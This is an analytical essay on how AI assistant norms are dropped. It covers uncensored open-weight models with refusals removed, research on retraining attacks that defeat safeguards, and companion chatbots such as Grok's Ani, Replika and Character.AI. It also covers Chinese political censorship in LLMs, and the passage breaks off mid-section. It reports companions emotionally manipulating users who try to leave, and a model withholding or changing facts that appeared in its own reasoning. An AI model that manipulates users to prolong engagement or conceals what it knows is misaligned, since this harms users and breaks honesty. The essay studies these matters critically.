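For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the fullest test of these models, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered", "unsafe" or "roleplay". Excluding other kinds of AI left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. Each repository usually holds one model.

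The method is rough because it misses altered models with unusual names and may include role-playing models whose makers never touched the refusals. The repositories also aren't all separate departures. Many hold compressed copies of models that somebody else altered, and a single account hosted 1,593 of the 8,608. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models without safeguards, which they identified partly from what the makers had built them on. About three-quarters were compressed versions of other models.

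Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. A script chose the altered models, favouring large and recent ones from different families. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, Sokhansanj edited them, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Sokhansanj also judged 300 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5 in 99.7% of cases about whether the model had complied.

On average, the unaltered models complied at least partly with 19.2% of the requests and the altered models with 80.0%. One unaltered model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. Larger altered models were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones. About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the alterations evidently hadn't broken the models, although we can infer little from this about how well they do ordinary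 work.

The requests classed as "unsafe" ranged from a phishing script aimed at elderly people to a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which conflicts with Chinese rules but which few developers elsewhere would forbid. The altered models' compliance with harmful instructions, including fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. This is more alarming than if they had become freer only with requests like the poem. Compliance rose least on requests for prejudiced material, perhaps because the people who alter models care less about those.

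Lin and colleagues tested a hard prohibition more directly. They sent the same 55 harmful prompts, five in each of 11 categories, to 84 uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 66% of the child abuse prompts, compared with 21% for the models with safeguards. On adult content, the figures were 40% and 15%. These numbers are approximate, because the researchers counted any response as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. Even so, removing a model's refusals of lawful requests will probably weaken its hard prohibitions too.

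### Why downloads don't count users

The number of altered models is still growing. WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of one type by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure isn't comparable with Sokhansanj's 8,608, which covers several types and depends on a wider set of search words. Sokhansanj's collection made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site in September 2025.

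Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of models in the collection, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. That is not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Someone who rents a new cloud computer each morning may download the same model every time, while someone who downloads it once can use it for years or offer it to thousands of others through an app. Software also downloads models automatically. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of a program whose routine tests keep downloading an old model that hardly anyone uses. The study uses Hugging Face's internal figures, which count at most one download per user per model each day. Even so, an automatic daily download would add 365 to a model's total in a year, while a hobbyist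 who uses one saved copy every evening would add one.

Labels can also mislead. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original, unmoderated Mistral 7B, which no hobbyist had altered.

The best evidence about what people actually run comes from an internet scan reported in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Over 293 days, security researchers found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that were running a popular program for hosting language models and had left it open to the public. At least 201 of them, about one in 870, used a standard prompt that told the model to drop its safety rules.

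This is a minimum, because the researchers could see only some of the prompts, and a model with altered weights doesn't need such a prompt. People with something to hide may also be less likely to leave their computers exposed. On the other hand, many of the 201 may have been running ordinary models on which the instruction had little effect. The most common model families SentinelLABS found were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, all from mainstream developers, but those totals may include altered versions.

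Uncensored models were rare, however, on OpenRouter, a hosted service that passes requests from programmers and companies to many models. On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj found just one among the 529 models there. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) report in *State of AI* that open-weight models handled about a third of the text on OpenRouter by late 2025, but most of that went to models from established developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. (These researchers work for OpenRouter and for a16z, which funded Hartford.) Role-play was one of the largest uses, so ordinary open models probably meet some of the demand for less restricted ones.

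Some businesses rely on uncensored models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that used them, 37 of which offered sexual or other adult role-play. The largest they describe had over 14,000 active users. But 71% of the web applications also offered models with safeguards or closed models, such as GPT-4o. The team found another 229 applications on GitHub, most of them for benign purposes. They classed 14 of these as malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling. The researchers treat this content as cybercrime, though much of it may be lawful.

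Uncensored models therefore seem to have a real but fairly small following. Nobody can reliably count their users, because running a model on a private computer leaves no public record.

### Free of the rules, dependent on the suppliers

Anyone who has a model's weights can easily leave the mainstream norms, including both discretionary refusals and hard prohibitions. On this evidence, the technology locks in neither. But the altered models usually remain assistants. Hartford described his own models as ones that people can question and get a response from, as they were used to doing with ChatGPT. The cheerful bomb advice that troubled Hunter is an extreme example of how a model can keep its helpful manner after losing its refusals. Some altered models do play other characters, but for most purposes users still want an assistant that doesn't refuse.

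Leaving is easy for hobbyists partly because they have no legal department to persuade, no business customers whose software relies on the old refusals, and little public reputation to protect. Three of Tillman's four routes for inertia therefore hardly apply to them. The fourth, training data, did apply but was a weak barrier to removing refusals. OpenAI or Google would face all four, so we can infer very little from the hobbyists' experience about how hard leaving would be for those companies.

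Hobbyists also depend on mainstream companies for each new generation of models, because training a capable model from scratch is far beyond their means. Sokhansanj attributed 4,386 altered models to Llama and found that growth in the number of altered models tended to jump after major releases, such as those from Meta and Mistral in 2023. Growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models came out. Hobbyists can change suppliers, and the share of altered models built on Qwen rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. But the supplier is nearly always a large company or a well-funded start-up. SentinelLABS similarly writes that, across self-hosted models generally, distribution is decentralised but "dependency is centralized".

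Uncensored models have lasted across model generations because hobbyists keep removing the refusals from new models that companies release. Grok's looser rule, by contrast, persists because xAI keeps training new models on it. If companies stopped publishing weights, the existing uncensored models would remain in use but gradually fall behind newer ones.

The International AI Safety Report, which WYSU cites, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. That gap matters little to a novelist who wants help with a murder scene, but it may be too large for a security researcher who needs the most capable model available. That researcher still has to use a hosted product on the company's terms, because altering a copy of Qwen doesn't change how ChatGPT or Gemini responds.

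### Is releasing the weights the real decision?

If others can remove refusals so easily, a developer's most important safety decision may be whether to publish the weights. While a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can watch for misuse, change what the model refuses, or withdraw it, but it can do none of this for copies that other people have downloaded. Llama 2 had strict refusals, but users could remove them because Meta had published the weights, and Llama became the family that hobbyists altered most.

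Some control is still possible after a model is released. Twenty accounts were responsible for 85.8% of the downloads of altered models that Sokhansanj tracked, so a hosting site could disrupt much of the supply by removing a few accounts. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face mostly waits for users to report problems and had marked only about 17% of the models they found as unsuitable for some audiences. A stricter policy would inconvenience casual users most. The researchers found copies of a third of the models on other sites, and the developer who spoke to NPR was already working to keep his software available if the big platforms acted. Governments can also take action against people who run illegal services, whatever model those services use.

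No single developer controls whether good uncensored models exist. If Meta stopped publishing weights, hobbyists could turn to models from Alibaba, Google or Mistral. All the leading publishers, which are spread across several countries, would have to stop, and each gains users and influence by continuing. A developer can still prevent people from altering its own model by withholding the weights, which matters most when that model is much more capable than anything already available.

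Withholding weights also has drawbacks, because people use open models to keep their data private, to study how models work, and to adapt them to languages or jobs that a large company neglects. Release is a crude choice too, since everyone downloads the same file. Unless some safeguards survive alteration, a developer can't let a novelist remove a prudish refusal and also stop a bomb-maker from removing a vital one.

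### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Researchers have tried to build such safeguards, with little success so far. *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, describes an evaluation crisis in the field because studies differ in their tests, assumptions and measures. A defence that looks strong in one study may have faced an easier test than one that looks weak in another. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that defences against harmful retraining erode as the training continues. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that safeguards remain vulnerable if they leave the harmful knowledge in the model. The paper's own defence made the attacks less successful but didn't remove the underlying problem.

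Some ordinary models may be harder to alter, though the evidence is weak. Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4% of the altered models that Sokhansanj found, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's specialised training may embed its refusals more deeply. Or hobbyists may just have preferred other models.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start looks more promising. WYSU mentions early research in which filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data made a model less likely to give harmful information. If that holds up, it would give a published model a hard prohibition that is much harder to remove, because removing a refusal doesn't supply knowledge the model never had. The drawback is that some of the same biology is useful in medicine.

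Filtering probably works only for narrow, specialised subjects. A scam email requires little more than persuasive writing, and a developer couldn't remove that ability without ruining the model for everyone. The same is true of erotica, offensive jokes and partisan essays. Developers who publish weights may eventually make a few hard prohibitions last, but they are unlikely to do so for discretionary refusals.

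## What do companion products drop, and what do they keep?

Most of the web applications that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models offered adult role-play. They are part of a larger market for companions, chatbots that companies sell as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A companion drops much more of the assistant form than Grok's ordinary chat does, because its purpose isn't to finish tasks. It has a name and a life story, says it has feelings, recalls earlier conversations, and may flirt or take part in sexual role-play. It also puts less emphasis on being an AI.

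Companions still answer whatever the user types, usually agreeably. Their makers generally claim to enforce the hard prohibitions, but it is less clear how well they do so, particularly with children.

### Writing a girlfriend

On 14 July 2025 Musk announced companions for paying users of Grok. The best known was Ani, a blonde 22-year-old anime character who would strip to her underwear on command, as Desmarais (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*. That day an X user posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and other characters, so the circulating copies are more likely to be genuine.

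One unofficial copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, gives Ani a childhood in a forgettable small town and a dog named Dominus. It tells the model that it is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship, that it is extremely jealous, and that it should usually be the one to start sexual talk. It also tells the model not to ask whether the user is comfortable with a subject, because asking feels unnatural. xAI seems to have added this persona to an assistant prompt. One line reads "Don’t talk and behave like an assistant", but later lines tell the model to act as a concise voice assistant that gives direct answers, and explain how to handle requests for the day's news.

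Ani's invented childhood breaks the "honest" part of "helpful, honest, and harmless" only as a novel does, since adults who switch her on know that she never had a dog. Her professed feelings are harder to excuse, because someone who knows that the dog is fictional may still half believe that Ani would miss them.

A prompt may be enough to create a character, but a developer can also train one, for instance by rewarding replies that keep people talking. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that such training could produce possessive behaviour even if nobody at the company intended it. If the copy of Ani's prompt is accurate, though, someone explicitly instructed the character to be jealous, in capital letters.

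The rest comes from the design of the app. An app can save details from earlier chats and add them to the text the model reads, so the relationship seems continuous. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, which describes tests from January 2026, found that talking to a Grok companion raised a "relationship level" and that a streak of regular use unlocked new clothes for the character. The app sent notifications inviting users back, sometimes to a sexual scene, and charged for full access.

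The hard prohibitions were unreliable. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, said one of its employees got Ani to describe itself as a child and make sexual remarks after minimal testing. Desmarais reports that Apple's and Google's stores were offering the app to teenagers at the time. Common Sense Media found that Grok's website didn't check ages. The one companion meant for teenagers, a red panda called Good Rudi, eventually began replying in adult characters' voices and with explicit content in long conversations.

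xAI reportedly dropped its erotic companion project in September 2026, after 14 months, and in October the British regulator Ofcom said that Ani could not talk explicitly in Britain.

### Users who wanted the old version back

Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion, opened in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of age checks. Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere at about the same time. The timing suggests that regulators influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it.

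*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Afterwards, users wrote more about sadness and loss, used more words connected with mental-health problems, and mentioned refunds more often. Some feared that their Replika would never be itself again. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't prove the removal caused the distress. People who post about Replika on Reddit are also probably more attached to it than most users.

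In March 2023 Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February, but not for newcomers. This fits Tillman's view that users' habits protect behaviour only in existing uses. However, users here protected behaviour that the mainstream norms forbade, and they got Luka to partly reverse its move towards those norms.

Something similar happened to a mainstream assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend or a romantic partner, and a petition to keep the old model gathered almost 6,000 signatures, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Two months later, it announced erotica for verified adults, which one analyst thought was partly meant to show these users that OpenAI had heard them.

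Six thousand people are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so a small group that cares intensely can evidently keep a default in place, at least while keeping it costs the company little. But the protest only delayed GPT-4o's removal, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The petitioners were defending a warm manner and a familiar personality. Their success shows that users can make an assistant's character harder to change, but it is very little evidence about whether they would fight to keep its refusals.

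The same attachment shows up in individual conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who had got used to a particular kind of attention and were upset when the companion's behaviour changed. One told her companion that she didn't know what had changed between them and that it seemed less invested in the relationship. Updating a companion's model may therefore hurt users even if it removes no feature they could name.

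### Children and the limits of the departure

Character.AI lets anyone create a character for others to talk to, and markets the result as "AI that feels alive". Families began suing the company in 2024, and the number of lawsuits grew. A widely reported case involved a Florida boy who withdrew from other people as his relationship with a possessive Character.AI chatbot intensified, and who later took his own life. Lawsuits are only allegations, and a death can have many causes.

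On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). The ban took effect on 25 November, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, and teenagers kept a restricted version of the service with a daily limit of two hours. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages. A bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that teenagers who lost a companion too suddenly might be at risk of self-harm, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Her concern is plausible given how adults reacted to the change at Replika, but it is a better argument for withdrawing companions gradually than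 for letting more children become attached to them.

Meta's case is different because the departure was in its written guidelines. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them.

Meta's response confirmed the norm by the International Court of Justice's test, because the company claimed no right to let its chatbots romance children. But Meta's staff had written the passages into its guidance, where they stayed until a reporter asked about them. This fits the idea that quiet departures from a norm have few consequences, while well-publicised ones provoke protest. It also shows that a norm nearly everyone professes may have little effect inside a company until outsiders are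 watching.

Neither company stopped making companions for adults. The pressure on them was about minors, and it would probably have been just as strong even if no assistant had ever refused to write erotica.

### What happens at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence about how companions behave. It reports that people often say goodbye to a chatbot when they could simply close the app. Farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some very long ones. A farewell signals that a user is about to leave, which gives the software an opportunity to stop them.

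The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to improve users' wellbeing, produced none.

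The category of manipulative replies is broad. About a third were complaints that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also make, but 13% described physically restraining the user or implied that they needed permission to go. It is also hard to know whom to blame, because members of the public write many of the characters on apps such as Character.AI, and some of the clinginess may come from them and not from the company.

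The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They paid 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies, chosen at random, and could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
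|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A plea not to leave, because Jessie needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

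The extra time was short, and nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. Guilt played no measurable part, but it might in a relationship that had lasted for months. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions often expressed needs and that they felt responsible for meeting those needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it.

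Given these results, if a company rewarded its model for every extra message a user sent, the model would learn to prefer all five manipulative replies to the friendly goodbye, even if no employee ever wrote a needy line. The company might still regret this, because in another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, particularly when the farewells were needy or coercive.

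Flourish is only one app, but it shows that a companion can let people leave without manipulating them. The manipulation is therefore a design choice or a failure to check the product, and a regulator could ban it without banning companions.

### Company for people who have none

Lonely people can benefit from these products. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In part of that work, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. This is decent evidence of short-term relief, but a week is too short to show whether people go on to see their friends more or less. The companion in the study also wasn't designed to keep them talking.

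Some users have few alternatives. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told an AI that confiding in one made her sad because it felt as though she had no one else. It would be harsh to take the companion away from her just because a human friend would be better. The stronger objection is to selling her a companion whose maker earns more if she stays lonely. Subscriptions, adverts and paid extras all reward long use, so helping her make friends would go against the company's financial interest.

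The free-expression argument for Grok also applies to companion products. Romance and sexual fiction are lawful, and an adult who knows they are talking to software and enjoys it doesn't obviously need protection.

### How many people use them?

Estimates of how many people use companion apps vary widely with what they count. De Freitas and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people worldwide use companion apps, while Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) says that Chai and Replika have millions of active users. It also cites an earlier De Freitas study in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. In a Common Sense Media survey cited in El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, 72% of teenagers had tried a companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

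General assistants make companion use even harder to count. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?* describes a study in which 42% of teenagers said that they or their peers used AI as a friend or companion, and 19% said that they or their peers used it for romantic relationships. Because these answers include what teenagers think their peers do, they probably overstate individual use. Much of this companionship comes from products sold as assistants, such as ChatGPT.

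Role-play also makes up more than half of the text that open-weight models process on OpenRouter, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, a16z. Those models handled about a third of the service's text, so their role-play was roughly a sixth of the total.

That figure is based on labels that OpenRouter's software gave to about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The software read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and the labels start in May 2025. The category includes adult content and games as well as companions. The figure measures the amount of text rather than the number of people, and a long role-play uses a lot of text because the model has to reread the conversation before every reply. The labels show that demand for something other than an assistant is large among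 people who choose their own models, but they don't measure how common it is among the public.

### Rules written for companions

Italy acted first, under a privacy law that predates these chatbots, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million over its Replika chatbot. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. This kind of inquiry collects information but doesn't itself create rules.

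California then passed a law specifically for these products, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) explains that it excludes customer-service bots and many workplace tools. Loring (2025), in *AI Regulatory Update*, lists the law's requirements. A companion that a reasonable person could mistake for a human must disclose that it is an AI. Operators must publish a plan for responding to talk of suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

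SB 243 barely regulated companions for adults and did little about the design of companions for children. In September 2026, California replaced its rules on minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* says that operators must now establish users' ages or treat everyone as a child. For children, the default settings must limit use to two hours a day and turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, lasting memory. These defaults restrict several of the features that make a chatbot a companion.

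New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that takes effect in January. According to AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026), a chatbot talking to someone under 18 may not suggest that it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". It also may not claim a personal relationship with the child or present anything as its personal opinion. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* adds that it may not flatter the child or use personal matters from earlier sessions. Critics object that the law does not define terms such as flattery. In Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), an analyst asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins, which is a fair question when, for example, a tutor tells a child "well done".

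China's national rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. China, California and New York agree on little else about AI, but all three have decided that imitating a human relationship needs its own rules.

### Did companions break a convention?

Companion products mostly filled a market that the norms for mainstream assistants had never covered. Replika was selling friendship in 2017, and Character.AI opened to the public a couple of months before ChatGPT. Neither product started as a general assistant and then dropped the norms. Replika's customers had never expected it to behave like Claude, and California's law treats companions as a separate kind of product. The survival of these products is therefore weak evidence that a company could drop the norms from a general assistant and keep its customers.

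Ani is a better candidate for a real departure, because xAI already had an assistant and turned it into something else. The line telling the model not to behave like an assistant suggests that xAI expected it to behave like one without the instruction. If an instruction that short is enough, training data does very little to stop a developer from replacing the assistant with a different character. But Ani was an optional extra for paying customers, and xAI kept the assistant as Grok's default. Erotica for adults looks similarly easy to offer. Companies ran into trouble mainly when they failed to keep it away from children.

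The boundary between the two markets may not last, since people fall in love with general assistants too. New York's law covers ChatGPT as well as companion apps, and it requires both to talk to children much as a cautious assistant already does, without expressing feelings or opinions of their own or offering friendship. Developers adopted that manner voluntarily and could have changed it with a new prompt. From January, they won't be able to change it for users in New York unless they can show those users are adults or the legislature changes the law.

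## What do Chinese models show about who writes the list of refusals?

New York's law on chatbots and children takes a few design choices away from developers. China's government has taken away many more, and did so earlier. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow state rules on what those chatbots may say about politics to anyone, including adults.

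Chinese developers are a useful comparison because they build much the same product as OpenAI or Anthropic, with similar methods. DeepSeek's V3 even called itself ChatGPT. But a different authority decides part of what their assistants refuse. Chinese assistants answer political questions quite differently from ChatGPT, which suggests that the early American conventions don't bind everyone who builds an assistant.

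### What the law requires

China regulates chatbots much as it regulates social media. The government sets the limits, companies enforce them, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) watches the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe this as delegated enforcement.

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration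 of China before it opens to the public. Companies must also train on lawful data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

Registration is now routine. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed the filing in 2024, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) gives a total of 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. (CEIAS is a Slovak research institute that studies Asia.)

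"Core socialist values" is too vague for an engineer to test, so a technical standard supplies the numbers. The first version was SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from a national committee on cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to CEIAS, a company seeking approval must do the following:

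- It submits 2,000 test questions. These cover violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial and intellectual-property violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers.
- Its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within limits the state approves.
- The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in the set.
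- The company keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

The 5% limit means that Chinese regulators, like Röttger and colleagues, treat over-refusal as a fault. CEIAS doubts that the limit reduces over-refusal much, because companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. A model could pass and still refuse innocent questions near a sensitive subject. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong were the reason.

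The CAC also checks companies after approval. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

### The government's reasons

According to Pan and Xu, the Measures aim to encourage innovation while protecting privacy and public safety, which is also how other governments describe their AI rules. The Chinese rules differ in what counts as safety. A translator's note to CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, an English version of the standard, explains that the Chinese word *anquan* in its title can mean either "safety" or "security". The same word can therefore cover both protecting people from harm and protecting the state from unrest. An official who believes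 that dissent leads to disorder would see refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests as the same kind of precaution as refusing to explain how to make a bomb.

Having a government write the list has some merit. A few private companies in California chose the mainstream refusals without asking the public, while a law at least applies equally to every company. Some of the standard's categories, such as discrimination, would also be familiar to an American developer. But the Chinese list protects the government that wrote it from criticism, and people can't easily judge whether the rules are fair if the rules restrict what they can read about that government.

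### Data, training and filters

A developer can enforce these rules at three stages, the first of which is the choice of training data. Decades of censorship have left gaps in Chinese-language text, especially about protests, and a model can't reproduce information missing from the text it was trained on. State media fill some of these gaps. *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment, published in Nature, in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 pieces of state-scripted Chinese news. The resulting model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 pieces, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

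CEIAS describes research in which DeepSeek R1 still censored its answers when people ran it on their own computers instead of using DeepSeek's website, so the censorship must be partly in the model itself. In another study, R1 mentioned facts in its private reasoning that it then omitted from its final answer or changed. R1 had evidently learned those facts during pretraining, and post-training probably taught it to withhold them.

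Finally, a company can put filters around the finished model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied these filters separately from refusals trained into the model. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger it, with versions of each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, they asked five services every question five times and decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers, which let them see answers that the servers sent but the web page never showed.

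| Service | English questions blocked | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

These figures count any question that the service blocked at least once in five attempts. A model that has learned to refuse or to give the official line rarely needs a filter, so Doubao's low rate doesn't mean that its answers are uncensored.

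The services block replies at several points. Some check the question before the model sees it, and four of the five blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" this way in both forms of Chinese. Some also stop after searching the web but before writing an answer. Others check the answer as the model writes it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping and the server sent the full reply, but the page replaced it with a content warning.

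The services blocked questions very consistently, since a filter that looks for certain words finds them every time. They blocked answers erratically. In 349 cases a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so on all five attempts in only 29 of those cases. A model words its answer differently each time, so it may mention a forbidden subject on one attempt but not the next.

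Ablove and colleagues think companies use filters because trained refusals aren't reliable enough to satisfy a strict law. Chinese companies were filtering chat messages and search queries by keyword long before ChatGPT, so part of the way these assistants refuse comes from China's own internet industry rather than from American conventions.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu's study, published in February 2026, is the most thorough measurement of what the models themselves refuse. They drew 145 questions on Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports on China, events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones. For nearly every model, they held 100 separate conversations, asking all the questions in random order each time.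 A program counted short answers containing phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals, and its classifications matched those of human judges more than 90% of the time.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' rates ranged from zero, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to 2.8%, for an uncensored version of Llama 2. The ordinary Llama 2 was also within that range, although it has a record of refusing harmless requests that contain words like "kill". The Chinese models' refusals were about politics. A model can refuse often on one subject and rarely on another, depending on what its developer worried about.

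Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even with refusals excluded, and some of their answers were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. An error like that could be a simple mistake by a model with little training data about him, but it keeps the truth from the user as effectively as a refusal would.

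Pan and Xu checked several explanations other than the law. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that gaps in Chinese-language text were not the whole cause. The difference between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, about matters such as regulations and historical events. This suggests that the cause was not simply that Chinese developers had less money or more cautious customers, since either should make their models refuse more on every subject.

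The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. This is only weak evidence that the Measures increased refusals, because ChatGLM is a single model and came from an academic group, which may have been less inclined to censor anyway.

The researchers warn that their study doesn't prove that the law caused the refusals, because they couldn't compare the same company with and without the law. They also tested the models through the programming interface, so they didn't measure the filters that ordinary users encounter. The law very likely has some effect, since companies must pass a test on political answers before launch, but how much of the 60% or the 36% it explains is unknown.

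### Answers about Estonia and Australia

The Measures concern China, but they also seem to affect answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food to elections, human rights and foreign policy. The model Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far it shifted from the country in the question to China.

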